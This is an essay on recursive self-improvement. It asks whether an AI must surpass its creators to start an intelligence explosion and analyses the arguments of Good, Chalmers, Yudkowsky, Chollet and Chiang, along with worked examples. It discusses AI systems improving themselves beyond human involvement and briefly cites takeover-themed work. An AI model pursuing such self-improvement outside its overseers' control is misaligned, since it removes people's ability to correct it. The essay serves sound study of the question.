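# Recursive self-improvement: must an AI be smarter than its creators to start improving itself?

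## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. If each round adds enough to the system's ability to make the next improvement, the outcome would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability. Researchers disagree about how capable the first system has to be. It may need to be smarter than its creators, or only to match them, or only to be skilled at inventing and testing AI designs.

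In the classic statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good started from an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

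Good's definition sets a high bar, but his argument requires much less because it depends on only one activity, designing machines. The argument would work equally well for a machine that designed machines better than anyone alive but was hopeless at law or poetry. Good therefore gave a reason to think that ultraintelligence is enough to start an intelligence explosion, but left open whether something weaker would also be enough.

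Good does not seem to have thought the difference mattered much in practice. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that guess, but if it was right, it hardly matters whether the explosion needs a machine equal to its makers or one far beyond them.

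### Improving, and getting better at improving

Self-improvement in the plain sense is any lasting change a system makes to itself that raises its performance. Revising a single answer does not count, because the system starts the next task unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes such local fixes from changes that persist into later work, and both from changes to the procedure that generates and accepts later changes. The process is recursive only if a change alters that procedure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the test as "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced".

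Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model wrapped in software that lets it read and edit files, fixes 40 out of 100 bugs it has never seen before. It then rewrites its own search tool, and the new version of the agent fixes 50. The agent has improved itself, but the improvement may not be recursive, because the new search tool might help it find faulty lines in other people's programs without helping it find weaknesses in its own design.

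Researchers can test this by giving the old agent and the new agent the same computing time to improve the original agent's code. If the two resulting successors each fix 50 bugs, the rewrite improved bug-fixing but not the agent's skill at improving agents. If the new agent's successor fixes 58 while the old agent's fixes 50, and the gap holds up over repeated runs, the rewrite has made the agent better at improving agents.

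Liu, Feng and colleagues' survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), asks for a comparison of this kind because an improvement procedure that never changes can produce a long series of ever stronger agents. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, run on failures the system has not learned from. The self-revised improver has to beat its parent, so a revision that changes nothing fails. It also has to beat a revision of the same parent made without the knowledge gained from earlier repairs. Meeting this second condition shows that past experience of improving helped with the new improvement.

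Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", made much the same distinction two decades earlier. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) calls human culture a weakly self-improving process. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so culture grows at an accelerating pace, but the brains doing the work stay roughly constant. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains feed back into the intelligence that produces them. A seed AI is a first AI designed to improve itself this way by understanding and modifying its own workings. In Yudkowsky's account, human programmers do nearly all the improving at first, and the feedback matters only once the system has some intelligence to use.

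In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the "self" in "self-improvement" only to mean that the process acts on itself, whatever its parts are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that those parts can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. An AI company could therefore improve itself in this sense, without any one program rewriting its own code. The question is then how much of the work the company's AI must be able to do, and how well.

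### The parts a system could change

Most leading AI systems today are built around a large language model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training sets by running data and feedback through the model many times. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the surrounding code, prompts, tools and memory that make the model act as an agent. The model and scaffold both run on chips.

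Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is the part that may change in round $k$, such as the weights or the scaffold. $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on the results. $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, which proposes, tests, selects and applies the change. If $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same across rounds, the system may improve a great deal, but always by the same method. Full recursion requires that $\mathcal{I}$ also change and become better at improving the system.

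The parts differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI to change. A scaffold is mostly text, so an agent can edit it and test the result immediately, and most current self-improving agents change only the scaffold. Changing the weights takes further training, and a change to the training process can be judged only by the next model it produces. Chips take the longest to change. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. Software has the shortest delays, because each round requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because each round requires building new factories. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and thinks software improvements alone might be enough for rapid and accelerating progress.

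A system can also improve its successors without changing any design. The next model can learn from the papers, proofs, software tools and worked solutions that an AI produces, and Genewein and colleagues count this as a route to recursive improvement. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which reached superhuman play by learning from its own games. As its play improved, its games became better training material, which improved its play further. AlphaZero did not change the learning method its human designers had written, so it is a borderline case by the stricter tests above. But it shows that a system may need to know little about AI to take part in its own improvement.

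### Exceeding whom, and at what

Whether an AI must "exceed its creators" depends on who the creators are. Genewein and colleagues raise this difficulty ("compared to which humans?") and pick two reference points. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. But the median human cannot design a language model, so an AI could beat the average person at nearly everything and still be useless for AI research.

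Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual. That is a more natural bar, but modern AI systems are the work of laboratories with large staffs who divide the work among them, so an AI that surpassed the best single researcher might still fall well short of the whole staff. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do it perhaps ten times faster.

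The experts in that comparison have only the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise rise over time. Without a fixed date, humans could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one and then letting it solve the problem. The word "creators" is ambiguous for the same reason. When researchers build a new model with heavy help from the previous one, it is unclear whether the new model has to outdo the researchers alone or the researchers together with their AI.

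One could also count a whole civilisation as the system's creator, since a language model learns from text that millions of people wrote and runs on machines that a worldwide industry produces. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls parity with humanity's combined intellectual ability the "civilization baseline". The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that Bostrom never explained how a single project could reach that level quickly. The rest of the world is also trying to innovate, and much of what helps the project would help everyone else too. Hanson's objection is about whether one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which a system doesn't have to do to make a better version of itself.

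"Exceed" is just as ambiguous. It can mean being better at everything, which is Good's sense, being better at AI design alone, or being faster and more numerous without being better at anything. An operator can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run many copies in parallel, and speed them up with more computing power, none of which is possible with a person. Whether a thousand copies of a mediocre AI researcher would outproduce a laboratory of better ones depends on how well the work divides and how often it requires a good idea. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI "no better than humans at AI research" would still speed the field up this way. They also note that however fast researchers think, they still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

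The answer depends on what "smarter" and "creators" mean. An AI might work faster than any member of the laboratory that built it and run more experiments than the whole laboratory can, but have no better judgement than any of its members.

### Three thresholds

A further ambiguity lies in what the system is supposed to start. There are at least three points that people have in mind.

The starting threshold is the ability to make at least one real, lasting improvement to oneself or a successor. This ability can be modest, especially when someone else decides what counts as real. Every improvement process needs an evaluator, which is the test, program or person that judges whether a proposed change is an improvement. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supplied. Such a system can cross the starting threshold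 with very little understanding of what intelligence is or how to increase it.

The independence threshold is the point at which the cycle can continue without human researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggests in *Planned Obsolescence* that we think about it by imagining all the humans gone. Farm output would fall to zero, as it would have at any time in history, because tractors need people to run them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could keep going alone, however poorly. She doubts that AI research has reached it. If AI agents replaced every human researcher, she expects they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be totally shocked to learn otherwise. People may not notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

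Independence is a matter of degree, too. An AI that needs no help with research may still depend on people for chips and electricity, and Cotra sets separate, later milestones for AI production. An AI can also be very useful without being independent. Cotra guesses that farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machinery, yet the machinery produces nothing on its own.

The acceleration threshold is the point at which each round of improvement makes later rounds faster or larger, so that progress speeds up. Some feedback exists long before that point. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last, a difference too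 small to notice.

Even a strong self-improvement loop can produce smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an agent's first round adds 10 points to its score. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the agent can keep improving forever, but its total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each round instead adds 10% more than the last, the gains keep growing for as long as the pattern holds. The first round adds 10 points in either case, so it doesn't show which pattern will follow.

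That agent with its shrinking gains may need no human help, so it could be past the independence threshold and never accelerate. Progress can also accelerate while still depending on humans. If each AI helps a laboratory's staff build the next one sooner, progress can speed up year after year but would still stop if the staff stopped working. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-Improving AI* (2007) makes a related point about parity, where an AI does AI research as well as its makers but no better. If humans can, given enough time, build an artificial intellect equal to their own, it could then build another equal, but it does not logically follow that either the humans or the machine could keep improving without limit.

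The thresholds also require different abilities. Getting started may take only some coding skill and a good test to run against. Continuing without people takes everything they were contributing, including the research judgement to choose problems worth pursuing and tell real results from false ones. Acceleration depends partly on things outside the system, such as how fast the easy improvements run out and how long each experiment takes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, while reliable acceleration remains unproven. Existing systems have therefore passed the starting threshold, but this is little evidence of how much ability the other two require.

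Writers on the subject give three main answers. Some hold that an AI can start improving itself if it can invent, build and test better AI, even if it has no other talent. Others hold that it only needs to match its makers at AI research, because it can work faster than they do and in many copies. The oldest answer, which comes from Good and which the philosopher David Chalmers later set out as a formal argument, is that an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that has already surpassed its makers.

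## Arguments that an AI must first surpass its creators

Good argued in a few sentences that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers split this argument into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

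Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He expects AI within centuries and each later step within decades, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build them.

In this argument, people can do all the development needed to reach AI+. Chalmers calls the step from AI to AI+ the extension premise, and supports it by pointing out that engineers can usually improve on a method that has just worked. For example, programmers can revise a program, run a learning algorithm for longer, or replace the algorithm with a better one. Some methods can't be extended this way: parents produce human-level intelligence but have no prospect of doing it better, and making a software copy of a brain more exact doesn't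 make it more intelligent than the brain. Chalmers allows that the human ability to create intelligence might happen to stop exactly at the human level, but sees little reason to expect that.

### Why the machine's lead over its makers matters

The machine takes over the design work at the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers supports with an induction. The first AI+ builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. If each is more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed ratio, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This assumes that each machine can build the next, which Chalmers defends with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

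Write $G(x)$ for the intelligence of a system $x$, and $G'(x)$ for the highest intelligence that $x$ is able to create. The thesis is then

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad \text{whenever } G(a) > G(b)$$

Suppose the makers score 100 on a scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so the best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they can build. They have already built a 110, so the machine can build a 121, which can build a 133, and 49 such generations bring a hundredfold increase.

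This proof requires the machine to be more intelligent than its makers. Because they built the machine, it can improve on itself only by building a better machine than they did, and the thesis guarantees that only for a system more intelligent than they are. If the machine and its makers were both at 100, the inequality would not apply, because it compares systems of different intelligence.

That is a limit of the proof, though, and does not show that a machine at parity would fail. The induction can begin only if humans can build something better than themselves, so that $G'(\text{us}) > G(\text{us})$. On Chalmers's assumptions, a machine that equalled its makers could therefore also build something better than itself, provided that equal intelligence brought equal design skill. For example, if people who score 100 can build a machine that scores 110, then a machine that scores 100 can do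 so too. Chalmers also notes that the climb could in principle begin well below the human level.

The argument therefore shows that surpassing humans is sufficient, if the proportionality thesis is true, but not that it is necessary. The claim "If there is AI+, there will be AI++" is consistent with AI++ arriving some other way.

Whether being smarter than us is sufficient depends on who "us" refers to. An AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but the induction needs a machine more intelligent than its creator, which today means a whole laboratory. A machine more intelligent than every employee but not the staff as a whole would be an AI+ by definition, yet the proof would not show that it could build anything better than itself. Chalmers addresses this in a parenthesis by letting the series start from any AI+ more intelligent than its creator, but that is a stricter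 condition than the definition of AI+.

### How good is the proportionality thesis?

Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument but offers only modest support for it. His main example is Alan Turing, whose design ability was greater than the average person's by a relatively small amount but led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This suggests that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. But Turing also had years of training in mathematical logic, which most equally intelligent people lacked, so he is as much an example of specialised skill as of general intelligence.

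Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could fail in several ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Whether the thesis holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first, so the argument needs a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

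The thesis had received little testing when Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in a later paper, also titled *The Singularity*. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it, since the prospects for a full intelligence explosion might largely depend on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains would converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that the definitions require every step to be at least a certain size. This makes the argument valid, but the thesis still has to establish that real machines would keep taking steps of that size. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) pursues this point at length, arguing that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

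A parody from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences may be the best test of Good's reasoning. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, though the argument has the same form as Good's. The likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit how well they can teach in any case. Chalmers suggests that a defender of the intelligence explosion could say AI design is different in these respects. It may well be, since a designer can change the machine's "brain" while a teacher can't change the pupil's, but Good's reasoning doesn't include this fact about AI design.

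### Programmers who cannot read their own code

An argument that an AI must first surpass its creators has to explain why a machine at the human level could not start improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) credits J. Storrs Hall with the claim that the process needs "hyperhuman capability" to get started, which makes it a catch-22, because people would need superhuman ability to get the machine they wanted as a way of reaching it.

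Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for an AI to start improving itself. He guesses that it is about human level, because people associate that level with general intelligence, though he does not exclude something lower. He also raises an argument that even human-level intelligence might not be enough. Human programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but they have not worked out how it gives rise to their intelligence, let alone how to improve it.

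A related worry is that even the simplest self-improving system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Getting smarter might not help, because a more intelligent system may also be more complicated, and Yampolskiy suggests that the intelligence needed for self-understanding could grow exponentially with complexity. A system that fully understood itself at first might lose that understanding as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself up by his own hair. But if understanding falls behind complexity at every level of intelligence, the obstacle doesn't show that an AI must start out smarter than humans, because a smarter machine would have a harder design to understand.

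A weakness of the argument from DNA is that a genome is much harder to modify and test than software. Yampolskiy himself lists the advantages of software among the reasons an AI might succeed where people have failed. An operator can copy it instantly, and source code "unlike DNA can be quickly modified". An AI might also inspect its own low-level workings directly. Testing how a change to the human genome affects adult intelligence would take about twenty years and require many children to tell the effect from chance, and no one could ethically do it. A programmer can change one line, run the old and new versions side by side, and keep the better one. People may therefore have failed to improve their own genome because the experiments are slow and unethical, rather than because they lack the intelligence.

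The contrast is less sharp for current AI than for the hand-written programs people once imagined. No one wrote a language model's weights, and reading them is in some ways like reading a genome. But the training program that produces them is ordinary software that people understand, and researchers have improved models for years by editing it, without being able to explain how the resulting weights produce intelligent behaviour. An AI of equal ability would start with the same advantage. It would also have the published research on how people built systems like it, a kind of record that humans lack for their own evolution.

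### Does it have to understand its own design?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel name one absolute prerequisite, that an artificial general intelligence "must become smart enough to understand its own design". They argue that human-level intelligence is enough for this, because some humans will understand the design by the time such a machine exists, and a machine with the full range of human abilities could understand it too.

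Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a machine must compete with the best human minds, not just the average human, to start an intelligence explosion, but it does not have to beat them. A machine bright enough to be a general household servant would meet the minimum definition of general intelligence but be no use in an AI laboratory. Until a machine can think analytically and imaginatively about how to improve intelligent systems, they argue, progress is limited by how deeply and how fast people can think. The explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

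Chalmers's argument requires an AI smarter than its makers, but Loosemore and Goertzel's does not, because they count speed as intelligence. If a machine can't find a way to improve its own software, they say, it can move to faster hardware. A thousandfold increase in clock speed would let a human-level mind do a thousand years of thinking in one. Owners could also copy a machine that had become a world expert and get a community of experts at once. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so by his definition a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would not be AI+.

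Whether an intelligence explosion requires better thinking or just faster thinking is partly a verbal question. Chalmers concedes in his reply to commentators that speed and numbers alone might come very close to superintelligence, and imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project took five years to do. Anyone who cares only about the effects on the world might call that an explosion under either definition. But the definition affects the threshold, because a machine that only matches its makers can set off the explosion if speed counts, whereas it may have to do something they could not if only better thinking counts.

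Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback is for the machine to leave its software alone and move to faster chips. This also seems to conflict with their prerequisite, because the machine wouldn't have to understand its own design as long as it, or the people who run it, understood chips.

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt that understanding is essential, since it produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Chalmers argues from this that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce AI faster. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a path quite unlike the human one, so the builder needn't know how human minds work. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*,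 an online essay, calls computing power the main "intelligence knob" that researchers have, and notes that they don't have to understand the networks that emerge when they turn it.

However, adding hardware may not be enough for recursion. Yampolskiy's definition excludes it because a system that buys more memory performs better without getting better at improving itself. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory does get better at improving itself.

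Trial and error can replace understanding when each trial takes little time and computation. Suppose that one in 1,000 blind changes to a system improves it, but that a system with a partial understanding of its own design succeeds with one change in 20. If each test takes a minute, blind search finds an improvement in about 17 hours and the informed system finds one in 20 minutes, so either method is practical. If each test takes a week, because it involves training a model, the informed system needs about five months and the blind one about 19 years. Running tests in parallel on many computers would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation. Understanding reduces the number of trials needed, so a system needs more of it when each trial takes more time or computation.

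Trial and error also depends on a trustworthy evaluator. Yampolskiy points out that almost any change to a general-purpose system improves it in some areas and worsens it in others, and that it's hard to say which of two programs is more intelligent if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Testing for intelligence above the tester's own level is harder still, and he calls it an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky's young seed AI could get by with little understanding because its programmers supplied the tests. If nobody supplies them, a system has to judge its own changes, which is much harder to do with little understanding.

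### Outdoing a civilisation

The strongest case for a very high threshold treats the "creator" as something much larger than one person. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018), and argued that none of the billions of people who have lived has done so.

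If people do build superhuman AI, Chollet expects it to be the work of a civilisation, made by countless people over a very long time with the help of books, mathematics, computers and the internet, which in his view hold more of humanity's intelligence than brains do. The first superhuman AI would be more intelligent than a single person, but a single person could never have built it. Chollet concludes that it could no more develop an AI greater than itself than "any of us can". To do so, it would have to outdo the whole civilisation that made it, as Bostrom's "civilization baseline" requires.

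Chalmers's argument has the same gap between the cleverest individual and the group that builds the machine. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with the help of technology. In these terms, Chollet claims that designing AI takes techne, and that more intelligence in a single machine won't make up for a lack of it.

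Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had described a seed AI as a machine whose general problem-solving ability slightly surpasses that of humans, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was more or less what he had meant. This is a higher bar than in his 2002 account, in which programmers support an immature system for a long time. The two therefore disagreed about whether a slightly superhuman system could start improving itself, not about whether a weaker one could.

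Yudkowsky's main objection is that Chollet's argument depends on a false general rule, that no single agent can get much further on a problem once a civilisation has put great effort into it. People had put centuries of effort into chess when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, and AlphaGo Zero passed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing itself. Chollet would have to explain why building AI is an exception.

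In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human minds combine badly, because people can share thoughts only through speech, which carries little information. He infers that matching a thousand brains may take much less than a thousand times the power of one.

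The examples do refute the rule as he states it, but AI research differs from chess in relevant ways. Games have fixed rules and undisputed winners, and a program can easily play millions of them. Kasparov needed no laboratory, but he still relied on civilisation, because he had studied the same centuries of recorded games as his opponents. Teams at large companies built Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero, using all the techne that Chollet has in mind.

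Yudkowsky responds to the record of human failure by arguing that people are a poor guide to what minds in general can do. Human minds share one design with small variations, and evolution did not specialise them for building AI. We can't infer from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that humans can't reach the Moon. An AI with more computing power, greater speed and a direct connection to its own programming tools could differ from people more than people differ from one another.

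Chollet's count of billions is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post on the essay, objects that the same reasoning would count against solving any problem that nobody has solved yet. Hardly any of those billions of people were trying to build a mind, and almost all of them died before computers existed.

Chollet also held that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but get no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, since they would spend much of their time waiting for computers. If the computers were a thousand times faster instead, and the researchers stayed the same, progress might speed up by a factor of 5 at most. He presents these numbers as guesses, but Chollet's claim requires faster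 thinking to produce almost no speedup. That is hard to believe, because AI researchers have to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

Another problem with Chollet's comparison is that it measures the machine against everything a civilisation has done, when the machine only has to make the next improvement. A researcher can find a training method that makes the next model slightly better without outdoing humanity, by drawing on what others wrote and using computers that others built. An AI can do the same, and Yudkowsky partly makes this point when he asks why the machine could not take in the contents of the internet. A civilisation's know-how is mostly written down, so a machine can inherit it without recreating it.

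Chollet could accept all this. He writes that future AIs will contribute to civilisation, as people do, and that civilisation will use them to build more capable ones. That is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense that counts people as part of the system. His argument therefore applies to a machine that has to improve itself without people, and it supports a high independence threshold much better than a high starting threshold. An AI that replaced its researchers, the chip factories and the rest of the economy would have to match a large part of a civilisation.

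Yampolskiy reports Hall's argument that a new AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself, because it could not compete with an organisation like Intel. If so, self-improvement would become worthwhile only once the AI surpassed existing firms, even if it had been able to improve itself long before. This argument assumes that the improvements the AI needs are for sale.

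Neither side proves its case. Chollet doesn't estimate how much of a civilisation it takes to produce one further improvement in AI. It could take the whole civilisation or only a few good researchers with a data centre. Yudkowsky shows that an individual agent can sometimes beat a civilisation's best efforts, but he doesn't show that this applies to AI design. He says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

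### A compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the sceptical argument to a wider audience in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. He wrote that the more we examine the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, "the less plausible" it becomes (quoted in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). One of those assumptions is that a sufficiently intelligent mind can create a more intelligent one. Chiang argued that we have no evidence that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to turn someone with an IQ of 300 into someone with an IQ of 350.

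Chiang's best-known example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Since a compiler is a program too, it can translate its own code. *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* starts with a slow compiler, C1. A programmer writes the code for a better one and compiles it with C1. The result, C2, produces fast programs but is itself slow, because C1 translated it. The programmer then uses C2 to compile the same code again and gets C3, which produces fast programs and is also fast.

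The improvement stops at C3, because C2 and C3 come from the same source code and so translate in the same way. C3 can only produce another C3. Yampolskiy describes a similar case with rough numbers: an optimising program run on its own code might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then gain nothing after a few more rounds. Yudkowsky had predicted this for weak improvers in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), where he argued that a process turned on itself should either stop improving or improve explosively, and was very unlikely to keep improving at anything like a human pace.

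The compiler example shows that self-application is not enough, but it provides little evidence about how intelligent a system has to be. C3 stops because it applies a fixed list of tricks and has used them all. A human programmer could think of a new trick and add it to the code, as the programmer in the example did between C1 and C2, without being more intelligent than all previous compiler writers. C3 lacks the ability to invent and test a new method, and the example does not show that doing so takes superhuman intelligence.

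Chiang replies that programmers can improve a compiler because they know exactly what it has to do, whereas nobody knows exactly what a general intelligence has to do. "How much can you optimize for generality?" he asks, in a passage quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*. He accepts that some improvement is probably possible, but says an explosion implies that there is essentially no limit. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* accepts that there may be a limit but argues that there is no reason for it to fall near the human level, which is only the level biology happened to produce. Chiang also overstates what an explosion requires. Chalmers's induction requires only that the limit be high enough for superintelligence, and a limit far above the human level would be.

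Like Chollet, Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to his essay, mostly agrees but calls his conclusion strange, because no one develops AI in isolation. AI systems learn from what people write and do, and researchers and AI work together on improvements, so AI is already part of the process that Chiang says works.

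The most direct answer to his IQ example is to make the steps smaller. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* concedes that a teacher with an IQ of 300 may be unable to produce a student with an IQ of 350, but a student with 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps reach 350. The arithmetic is right, and it removes the impression that self-improvement requires great leaps. But each step has to be possible for the mind that reaches it. If each had a 90% chance of being possible, independently of the others, the chance of completing all fifty would be about 0.5%. At 99% it would be about 60%. The series reaches 350 only if improving a mind at 349 is not much harder than improving one at 300, which is the proportionality thesis on a smaller scale.

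## Arguments that skill at designing AI is enough

Chalmers's main argument starts from a machine more intelligent than any person, but he writes that a system far below the human level overall could also begin the same series of increasingly intelligent machines. It would have to be able to build something significantly more intelligent than itself, and its successors would have to be able to do the same. He thinks this possibility is worth noting, though not likely. Humanity is the clearest example he can find of a system that can amplify intelligence, and he doesn't think it's obvious that anything less intelligent can do so.

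Starting below the human level also fits awkwardly with his proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligent systems are at least proportionately better at building intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 for intelligence and a machine scores 60. If the machine can build a successor that scores 66, the thesis implies that people can build one that scores at least 110, so they would not need the weaker machine first. If 60 is the best that people can build, the thesis implies that the machine can build nothing above 36, and each successor will be worse than the last.

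There are three ways around this. The thesis concerns what a system could build eventually, so a weak machine might start improving itself while people were still working towards a machine that scores 110. Chalmers also allows the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, such as programs that can edit their own code. People are outside that class, so their record as designers would put no limit on what a weak machine could do. Finally, a machine might score 60 overall because it is very bad at nearly everything, yet be excellent at designing AI.

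### An explosion in a single ability

Chalmers gives a second version of his argument without mentioning intelligence. He assumes that some cognitive capacity, G, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. He also assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that some capacity they care about, H, rises with G. H need not rise at the same rate as G. It is enough that for any level of H, there is some level of G beyond which every system in the series exceeds that level of H.

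His example of G is programming ability, and H could be scientific reasoning. If the best human programmers score 100 and write a program that scores 120 at programming, that program can write one that scores at least 144, which can write one that scores at least 173, and so on. Now assume that any program scoring above 300 at programming is also better at scientific reasoning than any person. The seventh program scores at least 358, so it is better at scientific reasoning than any person, even though no one was trying to build a program that was good at science and the first one may have been useless at it.

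A weak link between skill at designing AI (G) and another cognitive capacity (H) delays large gains in H but doesn't prevent them. Chalmers considers a case in which H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold. If G rises 20% per generation, that takes 38 generations, compared with 26 if the two rose together.

But the link might fail completely, with scientific reasoning leveling off at 90 however good the programming becomes. The programming scores would keep climbing, because that half of the argument doesn't depend on H. This would be recursive self-improvement, and it would produce excellent software, but it would not be what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question how far different abilities go together. They tend to go together in people, but they may not in machines.

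Chalmers suggests that the programs could avoid the obstacle by writing a separate program that is good at science, even if they aren't good at it themselves. Similarly, he says, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might well help the system create happy ones.

If the correlation between G and H fails, the system's programming could also stop improving. Chalmers mentions that G and H might amplify each other, so that a system needs plenty of both to make progress. If the program that scores 173 can write a better one only by running experiments and interpreting the results, poor scientific reasoning will hold back its programming too. Design skill is therefore enough only if improving it doesn't depend on abilities that lag behind.

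*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can rank minds on a single scale, which is a common complaint about the whole subject. The argument from G and H avoids this complaint because it only needs a ranking of programming ability, not of intelligence in general. Even that ranking may be a problem, since one program might be better at finding bugs and another at planning large systems.

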